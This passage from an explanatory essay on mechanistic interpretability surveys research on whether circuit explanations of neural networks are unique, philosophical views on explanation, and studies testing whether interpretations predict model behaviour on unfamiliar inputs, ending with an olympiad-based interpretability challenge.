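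In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute such functions and looked for every explanation of them, keeping the networks small enough to check all the candidates. In one network trained on XOR, they found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning logical operations to its units, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations that fitted each one, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out, which gave 159 mappings with a perfect IIA (the score for predicting the results of swaps).

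So neither the circuit, its interpretation, the algorithm, nor the algorithm's location was unique. Larger networks had more valid explanations. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, probably because it left less spare capacity, but more than one explanation usually remained. Language models are very large but also trained on a huge variety of tasks, so it isn't clear which effect would dominate.

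The XOR counts probably overstate the problem for richer tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, so each unit takes at most four values, and few observations can contradict a wrong interpretation. A task with millions of inputs offers many more chances to reject one. Many of the 85 circuits may also differ only in connections that hardly matter. Still, the counts show that a perfect score on the usual criteria does not establish that an explanation is the only one.

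### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can search for circuits repeatedly and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did this with five Pythia language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, and the researchers varied only how common its tokens were in the models' training text. For each model, they ran the ACDC circuit search three times on each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, which produced 75 circuits.

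Circuits from different bands contained different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections found for only one band also helped on the others, so these differences don't show that the models process rare and common tokens differently. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues suggest that the models have redundant pathways, and that small differences in the input affect which of them the search keeps.

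They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests correctly detected two mechanisms. The main result doesn't rule out small effects, since the tests would often miss an accuracy advantage of less than one to three percentage points, depending on the model. It also doesn't cover differences between individual features inside a component.

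Having many circuits for one mechanism is a fairly harmless kind of non-uniqueness, but other studies found more serious kinds. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. This does not contradict Makou and colleagues, who varied the inputs rather than the method. A researcher who finds two different circuits therefore has to test whether each can perform the other's function.

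Whether a circuit is consistent and specific to its task also depends on the size of its parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads and MLP blocks, were consistent for a given task. But they contained largely the same MLP blocks as circuits for unrelated tasks, and this heavy overlap meant they explained little about how a model does one task in particular. Circuits made of individual units were specific to a task but too inconsistent to describe how the model does it in general.

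*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of each group of units that appeared to explain an answer. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If this pattern holds generally, explanations may be least likely to be unique on difficult inputs, where people most want them.

### When any mapping is allowed

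Distributed Alignment Search only looks for variables along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, so a more flexible search seems desirable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed what happens if the search can use any reversible mapping at all. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

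- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as they do for text.
- Every layer's activations differ for any two different inputs.
- Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, since each layer preserves the whole input, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from the activations and calculate the algorithm's variable itself. After a swap, it can produce activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. The match is then no evidence of how the network normally gets its answers.

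Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the algorithm had a single variable for the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more had learned the task. But a flexible mapping reached 100% IIA on untrained, randomly initialized models of every size.

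Straight directions gave more sensible results. In the largest model, they came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their score roughly followed the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the intuition that this makes straight directions more trustworthy. Straight directions sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may add something that is not in the model.

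The flexible mapping had low IIA on test sentences containing names that were not used to fit it. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists for known inputs, not that a search will find it or that it will work on other inputs. In a separate task, IIA for one candidate algorithm stayed near 50% even with flexible mappings, apparently because those mappings were still too limited.

This result does not overturn Wu and colleagues' findings about Alpaca and prices, because they used straight directions. But a high IIA is meaningful only if the mapping is limited, and choosing the limit means making an assumption about how networks store information.

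### The case for realism

Realists hold that a network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this "ur-explanation" as the network's computations over the representations it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. By this standard, the Clock procedure faithfully explains a modular-addition network that uses it, but not one that uses the Pizza procedure, even though both networks give the same answers.

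Their main argument adapts one from the philosophy of science. Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning twice:

1. Networks predict new data very successfully. This would be a miracle if their internal representations did not roughly correspond to real structure in the world.
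2. Some explanations of networks successfully predict the activations at every layer and the effects of changing them. This would be a miracle if those explanations were not roughly right.

The first step is weak where shortcuts are available. The skin-lesion classifier, for example, owed some of its success to rulers.

The second step is more convincing, because matching every layer is much harder than matching the final answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite modular addition as a case that arguably meets this standard, and acknowledge that other explanations do less well. They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but their argument does not establish this. A network's activations on a given input are unique, but in the XOR network, more than one description fits the same activations and the same swaps.

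Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and on what they want the explanation for. Someone who wants to guarantee that a model is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. This makes their realism more plausible, since two explanations at different levels of detail can both be faithful.

Even a unique and faithful explanation might be impossible for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if a model relies on it and nobody can translate it into human terms. The field therefore depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak version holds that people can understand most of a model's important behaviour. They offer no proof and leave the question to future work.

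### Is prediction enough?

Instrumentalists accept a rule if it predicts what a model will do and helps people control the model, even if it isn't the one true description. On this view, having 159 perfect mappings is no more of a problem than having several good maps of a city.

Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) takes a position between this and full realism. Dennett describes a picture of 900 black and white dots in regular stripes, some of which have the wrong colour. Instead of listing all 900 dots, someone can state the pattern and then list the exceptions. For Dennett, the pattern is real if some description of this kind is shorter than the complete list. If a share p of the dots is wrong at random, an efficient list of the exceptions needs about

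900 × (−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)) bits

| Dots with the wrong colour | Bits for the exceptions | Share of the full 900 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 8% |
| 10% | 422 | 47% |
| 25% | 730 | 81% |
| 50% | 900 | 100% |

The same calculation applies to a rule that imitates a model's yes/no answers. If the answers are evenly split and the rule's errors follow no pattern, a rule with 90% fidelity still leaves almost half of the information in the model's answers unexplained.

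Dennett also argues that two people can reasonably choose different patterns in the same data. One might prefer a simple rule with many exceptions, while the other prefers a longer rule with fewer. Both could make money by betting on their predictions, and there may be no further fact about which pattern is right.

This is persuasive when the rules agree on everything that matters to the people using them. But rules that agree on familiar inputs may disagree on unfamiliar ones, as the equal-count and nested rules do. An instrumentalist can reply that predictions about unfamiliar inputs count too, so those two rules were never equally good.

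Rules that agree on every possible input can still imply different effects when the network is changed. For example, removing one circle from a Pizza network affects different questions from removing one wave from a Clock network. Which procedure a model follows therefore matters to someone who plans to edit or retrain it, though it may not matter to someone who only uses it. Instrumentalists who want to predict the effects of such changes need much of what realists want to know about the procedure.

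### Why a short explanation may not exist

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that advanced models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracking each molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can hold in mind takes up less than a kilobyte. If an explanation that short were possible, they argue, developers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

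However, a model's size is an imperfect guide to the length of its rules. The modular-addition network has far more weights than it takes to write down its formula. Many of a language model's weights may also store facts, and a short procedure can use a large number of facts, as when someone looks up a word in a dictionary. Researchers also usually want to explain one behaviour at a time. Hinton's point is stronger for tasks like recognising pedestrians, where decades of attempts to write the rules by hand failed.

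Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about exceptions is harder to answer. Much of a model's complexity may exist to handle unusual cases for which no simple rule works. A short explanation would leave out those cases, which are often where the risks are. Dennett's account involves the same trade-off, but here the exceptions may matter more than the pattern.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a poor record. In 2021, researchers found that a unit in BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to another kind when they used a different set of texts. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results, including that they were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many units, an approach they have worked on themselves. Their argument is about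 where to look for regularities and does not imply that models have none.

Even if a small circuit exists, finding it may take too long. A network with 100 components has 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to check. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many natural versions of the problem are intractable for ordinary layered networks, including finding the smallest circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour. This means that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can solve every case in a reasonable time. For many versions, this is true even of approximate answers.

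These results describe the worst case. Trained networks may be much easier to analyze than the hardest possible ones, and programs often solve practical examples of problems that are intractable in general. Adolfi and colleagues also found that some more modest questions are tractable, such as finding a sufficient circuit with at least one essential unit, though the rest of the circuit may contain many unnecessary parts. The results help explain why practical searches rely on shortcuts and why two searches can return different circuits.

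### Predictive features that people can't grasp

A model might follow a stable, useful rule whose terms mean nothing to people. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs so that an image classifier mistook each one for a randomly chosen type of object. They labelled the altered photographs with these wrong types and trained a new network on them. The labels looked random to people, but the new network correctly classified 63% of unaltered photographs, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten types. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that people can't see but that help predict what is in a photograph.

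Cameron Buckner's *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) considers what such patterns might be. They may be real features of the world that human senses miss, or artefacts of the way a network or an instrument processes data, like lens flare in a photograph. Artefacts can still be useful. For example, someone who understands why a siren's pitch changes as an ambulance passes can use the change to work out the ambulance's speed. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of these artefacts before they can decide which to rely on and which to discard.

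This is close to Goodman's problem. Unlike "grue", "green" has a long record of successful predictions, but a pattern that only networks detect has no record in human use. Its success on one set of photographs is some evidence for it, but not evidence that it will still work on photographs from a different camera.

People may be able to learn some of these concepts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that the patterns AI finds in DNA and protein data are often hard for people to understand, but that recent papers show interpretability can help. Explanatory Optimism leaves open whether this works for most such patterns.

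### Explanations that nobody needs to understand

Another response is to stop requiring that people understand the explanation. The Alignment Research Center has proposed that computers find and use formal explanations of networks, which could be as long and complicated as the networks themselves. A proof would be ideal, but it would have to rule out every possible coincidence among billions of weights, which is probably hopeless for large networks.

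In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu suggest using heuristic arguments instead of proofs. These treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection, and the estimate is then revised. Suppose a system does harm only if two safety checks both fail, and each fails on one input in 1,000. Assuming independence, the estimate for both failing is one in a million. If an argument then shows that a shared component causes half of each check's failures, both fail together on at least one input in 2,000, or 500 times as often. The first estimate could be wrong, unlike a proof, but nobody had to examine every input to make it.

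Researchers could use such an argument to estimate how often a model will fail in ways too rare to show up in tests. It could also help them detect unfamiliar behaviour without anyone having to put into words why the model behaves as it does. A computer would find an explanation of why the model behaves well on its training data, then raise an alarm if the model produces a similar output for a reason the explanation doesn't cover.

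This avoids the problem of alien concepts, but not the others. Several explanations may still fit the training behaviour, and they may differ on whether a new input is covered. The explanation would also include any shortcut the model used during training. The alarm might therefore not go off when a skin-lesion classifier relies on rulers, because that was one of the normal reasons for its answers.

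The proposal is also at an early stage. Christiano and colleagues did not have a general method for evaluating heuristic arguments, and finding good ones for a large network is a separate problem. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested a simpler version of the idea by trying to estimate how likely small transformers were to produce outputs too rare to find by random sampling. Extrapolating from the models' internal activations worked better than random sampling, but searching for inputs that produce the rare output worked better still.

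## Can an interpretation predict behaviour on untested inputs?

An interpretation is most useful if it lets people predict how a model will behave on untested inputs. Researchers can test this by building the interpretation from familiar inputs, using it to predict the model's answers to unfamiliar ones, and then running the model to check the predictions. They also need to compare these predictions with ones made without the interpretation, which might be equally accurate. Barez and colleagues recommend a test of this kind, in which people predict a model's answers to held-out inputs with or without an explanation of its components.

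Li and colleagues point out that researchers rarely check an interpretation by using it to predict a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. More often, they change the network's activations and predict the effect on its output. Li and colleagues tested predictions about unfamiliar inputs on small bracket models, and Huang and colleagues did so on a language model.

### The rules that 270 bracket models learned

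Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, including none. Each of these 18 combinations had 15 models with different random seeds. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, which the equal-count and nested rules label identically. The researchers then tested each model on 1,000 disputed strings and scored its answers by the nested rule. A model that follows the nested rule scores 100%, one that follows equal-count scores 0%, and one that judges by the first symbol scores about 55%.

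The models' answers fell into three clusters that matched these three rules. Depth had a large effect on which rule a model learned. None of the 90 single-layer models learned the nested rule; 18 used the first symbol and the rest used equal-count. Two-layer models were the most likely to learn the nested rule, and only 2% of them leaned towards equal-count. Three-layer models varied the most, with 20 scoring below 10% and 13 at least 90%.

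Weight decay made the models' behaviour more consistent, pushing one-layer and three-layer models towards the equal-count rule and two-layer models towards the nesting rule. A penalty on large weights should favour the simpler rule, so Li and colleagues infer that which rule is simpler depends on the network. The number of attention heads had no detectable effect. The recurrent networks they trained all scored above 60%, and none learned the equal-count rule.

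Li and colleagues conclude that models follow one rule or another rather than lying on a continuum. Their counts support this better for the equal-count rule than for the nesting rule. Sixty-six models scored exactly 0%, but only 28 scored 90% or more, and three scored 100%. About 130 of the 180 deeper models scored between 10% and 90%, so many of the "nested" models follow the rule only approximately. Models that settled on nesting often did so long after they had mastered the familiar strings.

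### Attention patterns on familiar strings

Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a model would use on the disputed strings by examining how it processed familiar ones. Each model gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so they recorded how strongly each head attended from that marker to each bracket. They looked for heads that distinguish violations, which are positions where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. A violation breaks the nested rule but not the equal-count rule, so a model with such heads has probably learned something about nesting.

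They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated violations from all other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contain both. For example, if a head's attention to the brackets of `()))` is 0.05, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.4, a threshold of 0.2 separates the two violations from the other brackets. Nearly all hierarchical heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend most to violations, while sign-matching heads do so only if the last bracket is a violation and otherwise attend most to the other positions.

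| String | Running total | Violation-detecting head attends to | Sign-matching head attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` (familiar) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | 3rd and 4th brackets | 3rd and 4th brackets |
| `)(((` (familiar) | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1st bracket | 2nd, 3rd and 4th brackets |
| `())(` (disputed) | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 3rd bracket | 1st, 2nd and 4th brackets |

Among the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both. No single-layer model had a hierarchical head.

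A hierarchical head on familiar strings was a good sign that a model would follow the nested rule on disputed ones. Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of those with such a head got more than half of the disputed strings right under the nested rule. But about a third of the models that did so had no such head. They may have used a different mechanism, since a transformer can check nesting even if its attention is nearly uniform.

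Li and colleagues also used AUC-ROC to compare this sign with other ways of predicting the rule. AUC-ROC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen nested model than to a randomly chosen model that isn't nested. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two nested models score 0.9 and 0.6 and two others score 0.7 and 0.2, the nested model scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75.

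| Basis for the prediction | New models, settings seen before | New models, settings held out |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

If someone has already tested similar models, the training settings alone predict a model's rule better than its heads do. For a combination of depth and weight decay that the predictor has not seen, the settings are almost useless, but the heads still help.

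The last row weakens the case for the interpretation itself, because a program that used statistics unrelated to nesting predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. These statistics included the share of attention on the last tenth of the string and the size of the largest attention weight. The activations therefore contained useful evidence about behaviour on untested inputs, but nobody had to understand the heads to use it. The heads do have the advantage of following from the definition of nesting, whereas the program had to learn from other models whose behaviour on disputed strings was already known.

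### Heads that predict a rule but work against it

Li and colleagues then tested whether the models needed these attention patterns. They flattened the attention of every head, so that each position attended equally to all earlier ones, and remeasured accuracy. Models with violation-detecting heads got worse on the disputed strings, as we would expect if those heads help to apply the nested rule. Models with sign-matching heads got better, so those heads had been suppressing the nested rule even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it. The results were the same when attention was replaced with its average pattern or flattened one head at a time.

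The last row of the table of brackets suggests a reason. A disputed string always ends with a running total of zero, so a sign-matching head attends to everything except the violations. It may pass on information that makes a badly nested string look acceptable. Li and colleagues conjecture that such heads may be by-products of learning to nest, or may do something useful on familiar strings and malfunction on disputed ones. The heads are probably not leftovers from early training, because weight decay tends to remove leftovers and these heads were more common in models trained with it.

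The ablation result depends on Li and colleagues' decision to classify heads by their behaviour on the disputed strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, ablating either type tended to lower accuracy on disputed strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on disputed ones, which may explain part of the difference. The study therefore shows that a head can accompany a rule and work against it, but not that most of the heads used for the advance predictions did so.

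Flattening attention had large effects on the disputed strings but reduced accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6% on average. The two effects had a correlation of just 0.24, so an ablation's effect on familiar data is a poor predictor of its effect elsewhere. Li and colleagues suggest that models have backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar strings and become unreliable on others.

Counting brackets is a simple example of such a backup in this task. Flattened attention still averages over the whole string, which is enough to compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Every false string in the familiar data has unequal numbers, so a model that has lost its nesting check can still get them all right by counting. The correlation may also be low partly because accuracy on familiar strings hardly changed, which left little variation to correlate.

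### The same test on English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger transformers, trained on the data of Qin and colleagues to turn statements into questions. All 79 had the same design and perfect accuracy on familiar sentences, where moving the first auxiliary and moving the main clause's auxiliary give the same question. The researchers looked for a head in the first three layers that, in at least 80% of familiar sentences, puts more than 20% of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary just before the model writes the question.

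Such a head was present in 59 of the 79 models, and 76% of those 59 preferred the hierarchical rule on sentences that separate the two rules. The reported figures imply that about 53 of all 79 models preferred that rule, so predicting "hierarchical" for every model would have been right about 67% of the time. Predictions based on the head would have been right only slightly more often, about 72% of the time. The AUC-ROC was 0.76.

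Ablating these heads changed accuracy on the unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average and left accuracy on the familiar ones at 100%. These tests therefore found no evidence that the heads supported or suppressed the rule.

### Predicting whether a language model's answer is right

Huang and colleagues asked a different question. They took one model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to predict which of its answers were wrong. They used five tasks and changed each in two ways that lowered the model's accuracy without changing how to solve it:

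- Prices: decide whether a price lies between two limits, with a different currency symbol or with typing errors.
- Names: find the name that appears only once in a sentence, with Chinese names or as a reworded story.
- Cities: give a city's country, with Japanese labels in the prompt or after examples from a single country.
- Exams: answer multiple-choice questions, with options called "Alfa" and "Bravo" or with an extra option that reads "The correct answer is A".
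- Harry Potter: follow an instruction to pretend not to know the books when asked to identify a passage, with longer passages or a reworded question.

Llama's training data are not public, so nobody can say whether they include prompts like these. "Out-of-distribution" here means different from the prompts the researchers used to build their predictors.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an algorithm that earlier research found in the model. It assumes that the model gives reliably correct answers by carrying out this algorithm, so an answer that arises in some other way is suspect. The method has four steps:

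1. Use Distributed Alignment Search to find the activations that store one of the algorithm's variables, working only with inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Run the model on the new input, and record its answer and those activations.
3. Copy the activations into the model's runs on k other inputs with known correct answers.
4. Work out what the algorithm would answer after each swap, and calculate the share of swaps in which the model agrees.

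For the names task, the variable is whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence. Suppose the new sentence mentions Tom and Anna, says that Tom gave something away, and the model answers "Anna", the second name. The researchers copy the variable's value from this run into the model's run on another sentence, about Mary and John, where the right answer was "Mary", the first name. If the model stored "second", its answer should change to "John". If the answer changes as predicted for 18 of 20 such sentences, "Anna" gets a score of 0.9. A low score suggests that "Anna" did not come from the usual algorithm and is more likely to be wrong.

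The method can miss errors when researchers infer the variable from the model's own answer. For example, if the model wrongly stores "first" and then answers with the first name, the stored value still agrees with the answer.

The second method, value probing, avoids the repeated runs. It trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the same activations, again on inputs with correct answers. The score for a new input is the probability of the most likely value. If the classifier gives France a probability of 0.95, the activations look like those of a clear case. If it gives France 0.4 and Belgium 0.35, the activations lie near the boundary between the two, and the method predicts an error.

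Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two kinds of baseline. One was the model's confidence, measured by the probability of its first few words or of the words that state the answer. The other was a probe that learns to separate right answers from wrong ones using activations at a conventional place, the last token of the prompt. Unlike the two new methods, this probe needs examples of wrong answers. These are the AUC-ROC scores for one change to each task:

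| Task and change | Best confidence score | Probe on last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Cities, examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exams, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and value probing was only occasionally competitive. Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines, but do not say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. From a baseline of 0.70, for example, a relative gain would give 0.80 and a gain in points would give 0.84.

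The baselines were often good on the original prompts but unreliable on the changed ones. The last-token probe scored 0.822 on the original names task but 0.444, worse than guessing, on the reworded version. On the Harry Potter task, the probability of the answer words scored 0.931 with longer passages but 0.491 with the reworded question. On the cities task, examples from Vietnam reduced the model's accuracy only slightly, to 89%, while examples from Suriname reduced it to 72%. The best confidence score fell from 0.933 with the Vietnam examples to 0.739 with the Suriname examples, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

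The method's advantage was largest where the researchers best understood the algorithm. For the exams, they knew only how the model picks an option, not how it works out law or algebra, and the advantage was small. The method also takes a lot of compute because it repeats the whole run for each of the k inputs, so they did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model.

Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so these scores overstate how useful a warning would be in practice. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a method flags 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. About five in six of the method's warnings would be false.

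### Does a useful sign have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably signal how it will behave. Li and colleagues, however, found useful signs of behaviour in attention heads that the models did not need. Both can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared many models that had learned the same task. A by-product of learning a rule can show which models learned it, even if it has no effect on their answers. Li and colleagues liken this to genetic studies that link traits such as red hair and tolerance of painkillers, and describe their aim as instrumentalist.

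Huang and colleagues followed one model across many inputs. In that setting, a useful sign must change when the model stops solving the problem properly, so a by-product that is present on every input is not useful. Features that the model uses are more likely to change.

However, activations in some early layers predicted errors poorly despite having strong causal effects, probably because the model easily computes the information they carry whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Locations in the model with higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally gave better predictions, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1.

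Prediction also depends on how researchers use a feature. On prices with a new currency symbol, a probe trained on the causal variables themselves scored 0.693, compared with 0.856 for counterfactual simulation. On Chinese names, the scores were 0.806 and 0.997. So part of the improvement came from testing what the variables do, not just from reading the right activations.

This is good evidence for using causal tests to decide where to look in a single model, but researchers still have to test separately whether an explanation with a high causal score predicts behaviour under a particular shift.

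### Interpretations that failed on new data

In 2023, Friedman and colleagues simplified models trained on bracket sequences and found that the simplified copies matched the originals on familiar arrangements of brackets but not on new ones. More recent doubts concern sparse autoencoders, which learn features by reconstructing a model's activations on a particular collection of texts. This objective doesn't ensure that the features describe the model's behaviour on other texts.

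Li and colleagues cite 2025 work by Smith, Kantamneni and their respective colleagues as evidence that changing a feature may affect a model's behaviour on one set of data but not on another. A feature called "harmful request" might therefore work well on the examples used to name it but miss harmful requests of another kind.

*Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a separate problem. Two researchers could study the same model with the same texts and get different lists of features. If the lists lead them to predict different behaviour on a new input, at least one of those predictions will be wrong, and the familiar data may not show which.

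Broader tests have also been discouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), from Anthropic and its fellows programme, describes an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and edits the prompts to learn what causes it. The researchers found that none of the common interpretability techniques they studied helped an AI agent predict how a model would respond to such edits.

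Models trained to predict the results of these experiments also made better predictions in various out-of-distribution settings. This result, like the general attention statistics in the bracket study, suggests that behaviour can be predictable without a human-readable explanation.

*Pando* (2026) tests the same question in a setting where the right answer is known. It fine-tunes a language model to follow a decision tree that uses some of ten named fields, as a lender might use income and age. An agent sees the model's answers to ten random inputs and has to predict its answers to other inputs. Some agents also receive an interpretability tool's output for the same ten inputs, so any improvement over the other agents must come from the tool.

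*Pando* reports negative results and argues that they matter because the setting is favourable. If tools struggle to recover a short, stable rule planted by researchers, they are unlikely to succeed at the harder task of auditing a real model. The test is somewhat unrealistic, though, because a rule added by fine-tuning may not resemble one that a model develops during ordinary training.

These negative results do not contradict Huang and colleagues, who chose tasks for which others had already found at least part of the algorithm. Researchers have no such partial account of most language model behaviour.

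### Findings that carry over between models

It takes a lot of work to find a mechanism, so it would help if a finding about one model also held for others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates five ways in which it might:

- Function: components in both models do the same job.
- Position: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
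- Development: they appear at the same point in training.
- Relations: they connect to other components in the same way.
- Configuration: their weights or activations have a similar geometric arrangement.

A claim such as "the third head in layer 4 does this" is unlikely to carry over to another model, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott tested position and development using heads that attend to the previous token, which form half of the mechanism for continuing repeated sequences. The test covered four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each.

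In nearly every case, these heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. Their positions varied much more than their timing. In the smallest models, they tended to appear in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

The timing agreed closely, with training curves correlating at 0.99 on average between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. But curves that all start low and rise once will correlate strongly even if they differ in detail. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the models' predictions. The models shared the same training data and general design, so this is close to the easiest case for applying a finding from one model to another.

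Agreement in function matters most for predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and it is the hardest to establish. For example, two bracket models can both have sign-matching heads on familiar strings, but on disputed strings one model's head may switch to favouring violations while the other's does not.

### A competition on olympiad problems

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public test on much stronger models, building on the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. Entrants receive a problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes. The model's answer is labelled "robust" if it does and "spurious" if it doesn't. Entrants can use the model's weights, activations and probabilities.

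The organisers change problems in seven ways. They reword them, rename variables, move the same mathematics to a different setting, add irrelevant details, add typing errors, or have experts make misleading edits that preserve the answer. In the seventh, experts make the problem unsolvable, and the model should say so. The proposal gives examples of how much such changes can matter:

| Model | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
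|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Rewording | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Misleading expert edits | 70% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Made unsolvable | 100% | 10% |

Each row describes one problem that the organisers chose as an illustration. The table shows that leading models of early 2026 failed in these ways, but not how often, and newer models have since replaced several of those models.

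The organisers tested two baselines on a model with eight billion parameters. A probe on the activations of the last input token predicted robustness with 58.4% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used signs of uncertainty during the model's reasoning reached 69.2%, but it measures how unsure the model is and does not identify which method the model uses.

Even the probe's small advantage may not be real. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), one team of entrants, found in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* that probes on individual layers averaged 50.1% accuracy. The organisers had reported the best layer's score, and the best of many near-random scores will usually be above 50% by luck. When the team chose the layer using separate data, accuracy was 55.2%.

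Their own entry uses a problem's difficulty to predict robustness. They trained linear probes on 497 other olympiad problems to estimate how long a reference model would reason about a problem, and predicted that easier problems would be robust. This was right on 28 of 34 labelled cases, compared with 24 for a method that used only problem length and 18 for giving each model the same answer every time. On the competition's hidden validation sets, it was right on 10 of 14 and 14 of 21 cases, compared with 9 and 12 for constant answers.

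These margins are tiny, and the team had used the 34 cases to choose the direction of the prediction. On a different set of maths problems, the relationship reversed, and the AUC-ROC was 0.346 instead of 0.883. When the team shifted one model's activations along the "difficulty" direction, the length of its reasoning did not change. The probe, like some of the heads in the bracket and question models, detects something predictive that the model may not use.

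Ishraq and colleagues also raise a more basic doubt about what the competition measures, because whenever two models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed. If a label depends only on the problem, it can't show how one model's learned rule differs from another's.

In a small sample, making the problem unsolvable was the change that most often made an answer "spurious". A model can solve the original problem by a sound method and still miss a contradiction in the new version. When the team gave contradictory problems to Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, one of the models whose robustness entrants have to predict, it did not flag the contradiction in any of 274 attempts. Predicting this failure means predicting whether a model checks a problem's premises, which is separate from whether it used a shortcut on the original.

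The final test uses problems that entrants have not seen. The proposal scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026, and the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website lists a workshop for 11 December. Štefánik and colleagues plan to report accuracy separately for each kind of change. This breakdown will be more informative than the overall ranking because it can show whether any method predicts failures on problems whose answer stayed the same.

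## When is it reasonable to trust a model whose rules are unknown?

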